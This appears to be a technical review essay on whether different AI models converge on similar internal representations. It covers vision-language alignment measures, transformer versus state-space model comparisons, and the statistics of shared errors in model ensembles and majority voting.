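Koepke and colleagues agree that the enlarged test is finer, and they consider it relevant for that reason, since identical representations would agree at every resolution. They also ran a control that makes a pure artefact unlikely. On the same enlarged collections, pairs of models from the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. An overlap of 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million, but it means that on average less than 1% of an image's ten closest neighbours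 are also among its caption's ten closest. Koepke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of about a thousand cover 1% of the collection, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration may be agreement on broad categories.

The trend with capability also depends on how many nearest neighbours are compared. On one million pairs, better language models were no closer to DINOv2 when the measure used the 10 nearest neighbours, but they were when it used the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues then extended the original 1,024-pair test to 55 language models and looked at models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark. When capability was measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted these newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately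 than their average similarity would have. Leaving out models with further training after pretraining did not change this. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued.

The vision model may be responsible for some of this levelling off. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the researchers did not test language models against equally new vision models. They also did not scale up the language and vision models together, which is the case the Platonic hypothesis mainly concerns.

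Short captions could also limit the match, so Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for the labelled photographs in the ImageNet validation set. Longer descriptions made the vision and language representations more similar, but only up to 100–250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language models had reached 83–92% of its value between two vision models, while RSA, which ranks all distances, had reached only 51–58%. CKA mostly reflects a few dominant directions, and the models agreed best when the researchers kept only the top three directions.

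Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. In one of their figures, however, RSA between the modalities came closer to the value for vision models among photographs of the same class, where only fine distinctions remain, than among the photographs as a whole. Within a class, it reached 77–85% of that value.

### Relations and distances

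Junwon You and colleagues point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The trend in CKA might therefore have weakened because models disagree on the global layout or because they disagree on distances. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

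One measure of similarity compares two models' *minimum spanning trees*. Each tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and the measure is the share of links the two trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would produce, and the share generally rose with capability. This measure and mKNN ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

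To bring distances back in, You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour or link a weight

w = exp(−|log(d₁ / d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the local measure kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the global measure kept slightly less.

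These percentages would fit a typical mismatch of roughly 15–20%, so the models seem to disagree moderately about how far apart neighbouring inputs are. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test has to give lower scores. They put more weight on how the rise in scores with capability flattened as the test became stricter, at both the local and the global scale. They conclude that models are converging on relations between inputs, locally and globally, and much less on distances.

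The global half of that conclusion is weak because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. Most of the "global" agreement therefore repeats what mKNN measures with k = 1, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. The other shared links exceeded the number expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

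### The lattice hypothesis

Shi and colleagues think the conflicting conclusions answer different questions. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. Agreement on all distances is the strongest. It implies agreement on the order of the distances, which in turn implies agreement on every input's neighbours and on the spanning tree. Agreement on neighbours doesn't imply agreement on the spanning tree, or vice versa, so the criteria branch and form a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis, taken literally, is a claim about the strongest criterion, but its main evidence comes from mKNN, which is near the bottom of the lattice.

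According to the *Lattice Representation Hypothesis*, the full list of criteria that two models meet describes what they share. This is close to a definition and would be hard to refute. A more testable part of the hypothesis is that the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet.

Separate training runs of a linear autoencoder can end up with different representations. The network compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch the representation. Shi and colleagues prove that under an idealised form of training, the stretching depends on the starting weights. Two runs that both reach the best possible reconstruction almost surely have a CKA below 1, and more data does not bring it closer to 1. Weight decay, a common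 penalty on large weights, removes the freedom to stretch the representation.

Training with different objectives can also change the distances between representations without changing which ones are neighbours. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive learners that learn from the same simplified world with different objectives. With enough data, a squared distance D in one becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a fixed parameter. This compresses large distances but preserves their order, so every point has the same neighbours in both learners, while their CKA stays below 1. Two learners with the same objective would also have the same distances.

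These proofs show how the pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported could arise, but not that it arose this way. Several of the predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions. An order-preserving change of distances also explained very little of the mismatch in the real vision and language models that Shi and colleagues examined.

### Language models compared with each other

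Comparisons between language models are more relevant to ensembles, which usually combine models that process the same text, and they show much stronger agreement. When Koepke and colleagues gave the long photograph descriptions to six language models from different families, the models ranked the distances between descriptions within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. Some of this agreement may come from the texts themselves, because two descriptions that share many words will probably have similar representations in almost any language model.

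*Embedding models*, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search, provide a different kind of evidence. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a translator that converts one embedding model's vectors into another's. It learns to do this without any examples of the same text encoded by both models. An adapter for each model maps its vectors into a common space, where vectors of the same text end up close together even if the originals were far apart.

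The researchers tested vec2vec on 65,536 texts of the same kind as the training data, in batches of 8,192. In one translation into the space of the embedding model GTR, the translated vector was closest to the vector of the correct text 99% of the time. Untranslated vectors did no better than chance. A standard method for matching two distributions produced vectors with a fairly high average cosine of 0.70 to the correct ones, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec, but almost never identified the right text. The vec2vec result is good evidence that the spaces have much the same shape, because the translator had no other information to use. But the translator is a trained network that can bend a space as well as rotate it, so its success does not mean that the original distances were equal.

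Agreement between language models also depends on how common the words are. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with embedding models on common English words. More frequent words had neighbours that matched better across models. The mismatch scaled roughly as 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, just as the error of an average scales with sample size. They infer that each model estimates a common structure with some noise, and that the noise is greatest for words that were rare in training. If this holds beyond single words, a similarity score measured on everyday text will overstate how alike two models are on specialised text.

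They propose that the common structure is a list of which attributes belong to which objects. A model's vector for an object X is then

f(X) = A (Z ⊙ M) + η

where Z marks the few attributes that X has, M gives the weight of each, A assigns each attribute a direction, η is noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Z is the same for every model. For Paris it might mark "city", "French" and "capital". The weights, directions and noise differ between models. Two objects with many attributes in common will be neighbours in any good model, but the distance between them depends on the model's weights. This would explain why neighbours match better than distances.

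Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rewritten vectors were often more similar across models than the originals. Subtracting each model's average vector and scaling the results to equal length also increased the similarity, so some of the measured difference between models is an offset.

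### Shared reality or shared data

The main alternative explanation is that the models learned from the same material. Koepke and colleagues expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. Comparing text models with image models does not fully avoid the problem, because people photograph and write about much the same things online. The models could still match because of what people post, rather than because both reflect the world.

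Some evidence suggests that models can converge without having seen the same examples. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 model-stitching experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi connected a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places and kept good performance. However, both collections consisted of ordinary photographs. A stronger test for language models would be to train the same architecture on texts with little in common and compare the results with models trained on the same texts. The comparisons of finished models described here cannot replace such a test, because those models differ in data, size and training method all at once.

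A shared objective can also make models more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained small networks to predict how a scene changes after an action. The networks had the same design, but each received its images through a different fixed vision model. After the first round of training, the networks' representations were usually less alike than those of the vision models. By the tenth round, the networks' representations had often become more alike, without moving back towards those of the vision models.

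Only the network that received its images from a ResNet, an older design without attention, stayed different from the rest. This could mean that architecture limits convergence, or it could reflect poor performance, since that network was also the worst at most of the tasks.

### How far the evidence reaches

There is strong evidence that models are more alike than chance would predict. The similarity appears in every vision-language pair that You and colleagues tested, and it remains after calibration. It is much greater between language models, where it extends to fine distinctions between texts. An ensemble of language models therefore combines the kind of models with the best evidence of similarity.

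The evidence that models become more similar as they become more capable is weaker. In the original study, more capable vision and language models were more alike, but mainly when researchers compared broad neighbourhoods. Newer language models have largely stopped following that trend on reasoning benchmarks. The vision-language trend also doesn't establish whether two language models become more alike as both improve.

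No evidence so far shows that models' representations are becoming identical. For vision and language models, the evidence against this includes their small overlap on large collections and the limited benefit of longer captions. Language models are more similar to each other, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on descriptions of photographs, but they may still differ on harder or rarer material.

None of these comparisons includes the closed models at the frontier. The newest models in the comparison by Koepke and colleagues are stronger than Llama-3-70B, which dates from 2024, but the systems companies now sell are well beyond that level. Extending the original trend to those systems would be risky, since it already failed to predict the next group of open models on reasoning tests. Many frontier models also learn from text and images together, so a match between their text and image representations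 would be weak evidence of convergence, because training has already connected the two.

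## How transformers and state-space models represent the same text

The Pythia transformers and the first Mamba state-space models allow a more controlled comparison than most existing models do. Both were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and split text into the same tokens, so researchers can compare their vectors for the same token. Consistent differences between the models probably come from the architecture, though similarities may come from the shared data.

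Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the transformer Pythia-1.4B with the state-space model Mamba-1.4B, and the transformer Falcon-7B with the state-space model FalconMamba-7B. They also included a 3-billion-parameter version of the hybrid Jamba2. They read every representation from the residual stream, which all three designs have, and did not examine the state that a Mamba block carries from token to token.

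### One dominant direction

For each layer, the researchers took representations of about 500,000 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and used three measures of how evenly they vary across directions. The first is the share of variance along the strongest direction, which would be 0.05% in a layer with 2,048 units and perfectly even variance. The second, RankMe, estimates how many directions the layer effectively uses. The third, IsoScore, reaches 1 when the variance is the same in every direction.

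The transformers concentrated a disproportionate share of their variance in one direction, while the state-space models spread theirs much more evenly. RankMe was higher in the state-space models than in transformers of the same size, except in the final layers. The concentration depended little on model size, and Llama 3 and Qwen2 showed it as the other transformers did. Across five different samples of text, no layer's value varied by more than about 1%.

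Jamba2 gives more direct evidence that attention causes the concentration, because it contains both attention and Mamba layers. After each attention layer, the strongest direction gained variance and RankMe fell. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed these changes. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also write that IsoScore rose after attention layers. That contradicts their conclusion, because a higher IsoScore means variance is spread more evenly, but the other two measures support it.

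### Similar capacity despite the different shape

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested whether a layer that concentrates its variance in one direction holds less information. For each layer, they trained a small network that compresses a representation to r numbers and then reconstructs it. They replaced one token's representation with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If a layer used fewer directions than others, compressing its representation to a small r would change the probabilities less.

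The damage followed a similar pattern in Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B, except in Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. Without that layer, the correlation between the two models' layer-by-layer curves was 0.86 at r = 64 and 0.91 at r = 512. A stricter statistic, which also penalises differences in the curves' height, rose from 0.64 to 0.83. The researchers describe the two capacities as tightly matched, which fits the results for wide bottlenecks better than those for narrow ones.

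Ben-Artzy and Schwartz then looked at individual facts, using the LAMA test set from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Its T-REx portion pairs facts from the database Wikidata with sentences from Wikipedia. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Western culture, continent, Europe". They trained a linear classifier to identify the object from the representation at its last token, again through a bottleneck of r dimensions. At the same r, the classifiers were about equally accurate on both architectures.

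Removing the strongest directions from the representations, or keeping only those directions, reduced the classifier's accuracy by similar amounts in both architectures. The transformers' dominant direction therefore doesn't seem to hold an unusual share of the factual information. However, the classifier's input is the vector at the word it has to identify, and almost any language model's vector for "Europe" contains the information that the word is "Europe". The test shows that both architectures keep this information in a similar number of dimensions, but it doesn't show that they store facts in the same way.

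### Neighbours that match early in training

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap on 10,000 tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using each token's 10 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Overlap was high between the trained transformers and state-space models at corresponding depths, such as halfway through each network, and the Falcon pair showed the same pattern. Unrelated models would share only about 0.1% of their neighbours with these settings, so chance cannot explain the result. Repeating the measurement on five batches of 2,000 tokens gave an average standard error of 0.005.

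Published copies of Pythia saved during training show when the match appears. After 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total, Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched those of the finished Mamba model about as closely as those of the finished Pythia. The spread of variance took longer to settle. IsoScore and the share of variance in the strongest direction stabilised after about 25% of training, and RankMe rose and then fell.

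The early match suggests that the overlap mostly reflects regularities a model learns quickly, such as which words are alike and which contexts they appear in. Pythia did not become much more similar to Mamba by this measure over the remaining 96% of its training. If a model learns most of its rarer facts during that time, neighbour overlap on ordinary web text would be a poor guide to whether two models have learned the same ones. Mamba has no published intermediate copies, so nobody could check whether its neighbourhoods settle equally early.

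### Are the models more alike within a single topic?

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compare transformers and state-space models, partly using CKA. They report that the two architectures' representations are much more similar on facts of one type, such as occupations, than on general text.

Ordinary CKA can make a transformer and a state-space model look different just because of the dominant direction. If a representation varies equally along 100 directions and one of them is stretched enormously, the stretched copy contains the same information, but its CKA with the original falls to about 1/√100, or 0.1. The researchers therefore *whitened* the representations first, using a linear transformation that gives each model's representations equal variance in every direction on general text. They estimated each model's transformation from 10,000 tokens of FineWeb-Edu,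 then applied it to that model's representations of the facts.

Whitening removes this problem but raises the score expected by chance. For two layers of width d and n inputs, that score is about d / (n + d) when variance is equal in every direction, as it is after whitening.

The two comparisons used very different numbers of inputs. The general score comes from about 10,000 tokens from 100 passages. For the facts, the researchers scored each relation separately, using one sentence per fact, and averaged the scores. Petroni and colleagues had limited each relation to 1,000 facts. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), T-REx contains 34,039 facts across 41 relations, or about 830 per relation. With a width of 2,048, typical for models of this size, the formula gives a chance score of 0.17 for the general text and 0.71 for an average relation.

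The figure of 0.71 is an upper estimate because the whitening makes general text vary evenly, but words for occupations will still vary more in some directions than in others. With a participation ratio (the effective number of directions) of 100, the chance score for 830 facts would be 0.12, and with a ratio of 300 it would be 0.36. Small samples favour the single-topic comparison whenever the ratio is above about 140. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz do not report the ratio.

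They did check how much the scores varied between random samples, and found an average variation of 0.15% for samples of 2,500 tokens of general text and 0.56% for the facts. The scores are therefore stable, but this check can't detect an upward bias that affects every sample equally. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an example of such bias, comparing an image-recognition network with magnetic recordings of people's brains as they looked at pictures. Ordinary CKA was as high after the researchers shuffled the recordings as before, while debiased CKA showed no similarity in either case.

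The models are probably more alike on the facts than on general text, but the whitened scores can't show by how much. The best evidence is the comparison without whitening, where the most similar layers had an average CKA of 0.78 on the facts and 0.52 on general text. With 830 inputs, sample size alone could raise a score from 0.52 to 0.78 only if both models varied evenly over nearly 1,000 directions, which is implausible for a transformer with one dominant direction.

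The reason may be repeated objects more than topics. The facts sample contains only the last token of each object, and *How to Query Language Models?* classifies just 937 of the 34,039 facts as belonging to relations that pair each object with one subject. In most of the others, the same object recurs, as "Europe" does among continents. Two models can then get a high score just by representing "Europe" differently from "Africa". A fairer test would compare equal numbers of tokens and use debiased CKA, which *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) adopts as its main measure for this reason. The test would also limit how often the same word appears in each sample.

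In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) warn that debiased CKA can be too low when researchers record only some of a network's units. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but researchers can avoid it in open-weight models by reading every unit.

### Matching individual features

Scores such as CKA measure how similar two models' representations are, but don't show what the models have in common. Sparse autoencoders can give a more detailed picture by rewriting each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or *feature*, tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text, such as years or the ends of quotations. To compare two models, researchers pair up features that are active on the same tokens.

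In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) were the first to use this method to compare a transformer with Mamba. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features for every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. These correlations averaged 0.74 and exceeded 0.95 for more than 30% of the Pythia features.

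As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also measured how well features match when the architecture stays the same. The average was 0.76 with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 with a second dictionary trained on the same Pythia model. The average across architectures was only 0.02 lower than the average across seeds, and over 60% of the features matched about equally well in both cases. The result depends heavily on the method of comparison, because comparing individual neurons instead of dictionary features showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

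The gap of 0.02 may be slightly too small because Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12. Each Pythia feature therefore had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia, and a larger search tends to find better matches.

Simple features also matched better than complex ones, a difference the average doesn't show. The best matches were mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features that respond to a more abstract theme usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The same pattern appeared between the two Pythia models, so it isn't specific to the change of architecture. Features with correlations below 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning.

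Matching features also appeared at corresponding depths. For a feature in layer 4 of Pythia, the matching feature in Mamba was most likely to be near layer 8. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, a different recurrent design, and found nearly the same pattern with slightly lower correlations.

### The 99.98% match

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026) compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They found that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned strongly with a Pythia feature, but this figure depends almost entirely on how they defined strong alignment.

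They recorded only whether a feature was active on each token, not how strongly. For each pair of features, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. This ratio, the *Jaccard similarity*, is 1 for features active on exactly the same tokens and 0 for features never active together. They scored each of Mamba's 12,288 features by its highest Jaccard similarity with any of Pythia's 32,768 features.

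The best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, and Nagaraj and colleagues counted anything above 0.35 as strongly aligned. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that they share 52% of their tokens, and the study's highest score, 0.412, means that they share only 58%. The researchers chose the threshold after looking at the distribution of scores and acknowledge that it describes only their data. No feature would have matched at a threshold of 0.5, which is still not a strict standard.

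The comparison also lacked an estimate of the scores that unrelated features would reach. Two unrelated features, each active on 1% of tokens, would score about 0.005, so 0.35 would be far above chance for them. But a Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens and a Pythia feature active on nearly all of them would score about 0.40 even if they were unrelated. A few Pythia features that are almost always active could therefore be the best match for thousands of frequently active Mamba features.

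The study does not report how often the features were active, so this explanation remains possible. It would fit the oddly narrow range of scores. Wang and colleagues, using a different measure, found best matches ranging from below 0.2 to above 0.95. Repeating the search after shifting one model's activity to different parts of the text would show how high the best scores go by chance.

Only three Mamba features fell below the threshold. One, which scored 0.3415, responded most strongly to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and a slightly lower threshold would have made it a match. The lowest-scoring feature responded to the slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that such features mark boundaries in a document and help Mamba reset its state, because it cannot access earlier tokens directly as a transformer can. They did not test this by switching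 the features off.

The third feature responded to various things, including slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12", capital letters in a Spanish film title and times in tables. Its closest partner in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. The researchers hypothesize that Mamba may have to combine unrelated formatting details because its state has limited room. But they acknowledge that Mamba's dictionary was also less than half the size of Pythia's, and that a smaller dictionary can force unrelated things into one feature.

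Wang and colleagues therefore provide the stronger evidence that the two architectures learn similar features, even though their headline number is less impressive. Both studies used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so neither shows whether larger models also learn similar features.

### The same algorithm with different parts

Two models could have the same features but compute them differently. Wang and colleagues examined this for *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", the model predicts "B". In transformers, one attention layer adds information about the previous token to each token, and a later layer uses this information to find the token that followed the first "A".

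Mamba has no attention, so the researchers looked for the parts that let it predict "B" after the second "A" when "B" followed the first. They replaced activations with those from a text in which something else followed the first "A". Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for "B" by 8 to 10 points on the model's internal scale, whether the two occurrences of "A" were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing it in layer 20 lowered the score by 0.7 to 2 points, and most other layers had little effect.

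In layer 17, a short convolution first combines "A" and "B" by mixing each token with the few before it. The layer then writes the pair into its state and retrieves it at the second "A". The algorithm is much the same as in a transformer, but Mamba writes the information one token late, at the token after "B". Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a task about who receives an object in a sentence, and they don't know why it occurs.

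### Why the architectures are closer than their names suggest

Pythia and Mamba both have a residual stream and were trained on the same text with the same objective. They differ mainly in how their layers move information between tokens. But Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite an analysis by Yoo (2026), which found that in both families, most of a layer's update comes from transforming each token on its own.

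Even the way they combine tokens is related. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that a certain kind of state-space layer and a certain kind of attention are two ways of computing the same function. Take a state-space layer in which the matrix A is just a number aₜ between 0 and 1:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ, and yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly expresses the state as a sum over all earlier tokens. The output becomes

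yₜ = Σₛ≤ₜ (aₜ · aₜ₋₁ · … · aₛ₊₁) (Cₜᵀ Bₛ) xₛ

This has the form of attention, with Cₜ as the query of the current token, Bₛ as the key of an earlier token and xₛ as its value. The product of the a's makes older tokens count for less. If every a is 0.9, a token ten steps back keeps 35% of its weight. One can compute the output step by step, with a state of fixed size, or compare all pairs of tokens at once, as in attention. Dao and Gu call this equivalence *state-space duality* and used it to design a faster layer, Mamba-2.

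The attention in ordinary transformers has no such decay. It also passes the matches between queries and keys through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to 1 and can put nearly all the weight on one token. Because of the softmax, a fixed-size state can no longer reproduce the result exactly. Dao and Gu acknowledge in a footnote that, despite their title, the connection covers only certain kinds of attention. The original Mamba, which the studies above compared with Pythia, also differs from the layer in the equations because it allows different parts of the state to decay at different rates.

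The duality therefore makes the similarity between the architectures less surprising but doesn't fully explain it, because it describes what a layer can compute, and training determines which of those computations the layer learns. State-space models also differ from one another. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that also fits the duality but can track changes in a sequence that Mamba-2 cannot.

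### Hybrids in current use

Hybrid models are also making the distinction between transformers and recurrent models less clear in practice. Lahoti and colleagues report that large hybrids now match pure transformers and run much more efficiently, citing 2025 reports by NVIDIA and by the teams behind Kimi, Tencent's Hunyuan and Alibaba's Qwen. The hybrids' recurrent layers include Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, another design with a fixed-size state.

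Newer releases include more hybrids. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model from August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. According to Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, its 52 layers combine Mamba-2 with some attention layers and with *mixture-of-experts* layers, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The research institute Ai2 has released a family of small open hybrids called Olmicro, which Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) associates with Gated DeltaNet.

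These examples show that several major developers of open-weight models build hybrids, but a developer's strongest model may not be one. For example, a developer may use recurrent layers in a small, fast model and only attention in its largest. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the attention mechanisms of 102 models, so readers can check individual cases. Anyone adding a different architecture to a panel of transformers needs to check whether the new model contains attention layers and whether any models already on the panel contain recurrent ones.

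## How shared mistakes are measured and what they cost an ensemble

Comparing two models' mistakes requires only their answers to the same questions and the correct answers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' accuracies, and q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂ their error rates. Measures of shared mistakes differ in how they correct for accuracy and in whether they depend on which wrong answer a model gives.

### Raw agreement and κ

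*Raw agreement*, A, is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. It rises with accuracy even when the mistakes are unrelated. If two models are each 95% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 90.5% of questions because both are usually right.

*Error consistency*, κ, corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a statistic for agreement between human raters in order to compare image-recognition networks with people. The agreement expected by chance is

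E = p₁p₂ + q₁q₂

and κ is the excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. Two pairs with different raw agreement can have the same κ:

| | Two 90%-accurate models | Two 60%-accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 84% |
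| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 52% |
| κ | 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.67 |
| How often one fails when the other fails | 70% | 80% |
| The same if errors were independent | 10% | 40% |

In both pairs, when one model fails, the other's failure rate rises two thirds of the way from its usual level to 100%. Measured by raw agreement, the accurate pair looks much more alike, and even two independent 95% models would look more alike than the 60% pair.

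Accurate models cannot have a very negative κ. Two 90%-accurate models can disagree on at most 20% of questions, so their κ cannot fall below −0.11. κ is also noisy on small tests. With n questions, κ between independent models typically varies by about 1/√n, which is 0.08 for the 160-image tests that Geirhos and colleagues use in some cases. They simulate independent observers to find the range that chance would produce, because a widely used formula for that range is wrong.

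### φ

The *error correlation*, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two models' right-or-wrong records. If d is the share of questions that both get wrong, then

φ = (d − q₁q₂) / √(p₁q₁p₂q₂)

When the two models are equally accurate, φ and κ are equal. Otherwise κ is closer to zero. If one model is 95% accurate, the other is 60% accurate, and the weaker one makes every mistake the stronger one makes, then φ is only 0.28 and κ is 0.15, although the weaker model can never correct the stronger one. A low value can therefore reflect a gap in accuracy, and neither measure can reach 1 unless the accuracies match.

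Geirhos and colleagues reject correlation as a measure of agreement, while *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* prefers the correlation coefficient φ to κ, because the two papers have different purposes. κ is suited to testing whether two systems behave alike, whereas φ determines how much averaging reduces random error.

Both measures leave out which wrong answer each model chose. This makes no difference on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

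### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong:

W = (questions on which both choose the same wrong option) / (questions that both get wrong)

If models chose among the wrong options at random, W would be 1/3 on four-option questions and 1/9 on ten-option questions. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, which raises W even when models choose independently. If one of three wrong options attracts 60% of the mistakes and the others 20% each, two independent models will choose the same wrong option 44% of the time when both are wrong. W also doesn't measure how often the models fail together, so two models that do so on only one question in a thousand could still have a W of 100%.

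*Chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA) combines the two kinds of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it to study AI models that grade or train other models. They replace raw agreement with the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

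A′ = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The chance level comes from the average probability that each model gives to the right option, written p̄₁ and p̄₂, and assumes that each spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. For questions with m options,

E′ = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

and CAPA = (A′ − E′) / (1 − E′). It lies between −1 and 1. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, as they often are for closed models, researchers can give probability 1 to its chosen answer and 0 to the rest. With two options, CAPA then equals κ.

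Suppose two 60%-accurate models fail on exactly the same four-option questions and are always certain of their answers:

| Wrong options chosen | κ | W | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| At random | 1 | 33% | 0.55 |
| Never the same | 1 | 0% | 0.32 |

Using probabilities lets CAPA distinguish a confident choice from a near tie, but it also makes the score depend on confidence as well as similarity. If a model gives 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of three wrong options on every question, two identical copies of it have a CAPA of 0, because A′ and E′ are both 0.52. CAPA also shares W's assumption that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, and none of these measures accounts for some questions being harder than others.

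### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Take three models that are each 80% accurate and vote on yes-or-no questions. If they err independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Suppose that on a random half of the questions all three models are right or wrong together, and are right 80% of the time, while on the other half they err independently with the same accuracy. The correlation between any two models' errors is then φ = 0.5. The majority is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.896 = 0.848, so the gain over a single model falls from 9.6 percentage points to 4.8. The probability that all three are wrong rises from 0.8% to 10.4%. Unanimous verdicts are wrong 13.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for independent models.

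The value of φ does not fully determine the result. The last three rows below all describe models that are 80% accurate, with φ = 0.5 between every pair:

| Errors | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 89.6% |
| Shared outcome half the time | 65.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 10.4% | 84.8% |
| Most favourable | 64% | 24% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
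| Least favourable | 72% | 0% | 24% | 4% | 72% |

In the worst case, voting is less accurate than using one model, because whenever the three models disagree, two of them are wrong and outvote the third. Pairwise correlations cannot distinguish this case from more favourable ones, so it is better to calculate the vote's accuracy directly when the models' answers are available.

### The jury theorem's independence condition

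Condorcet's conclusion that the majority vote of a large enough group is almost certainly right need not hold when errors aren't independent. Suppose each model is 80% accurate, and on a random half of the questions the models are all right or all wrong together, while on the rest they err independently. Even an unlimited number of such models reaches only 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 90% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 89.6% for three fully independent models.

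One way to rescue the theorem is to apply it to one set of circumstances at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can be independent given their common causes. If two jurors heard the same lying witness, the lie may fully explain why they made the same mistake. But the theorem then requires each juror to be right more than half the time even when the witness lies, which is implausible. Holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters are always competent.

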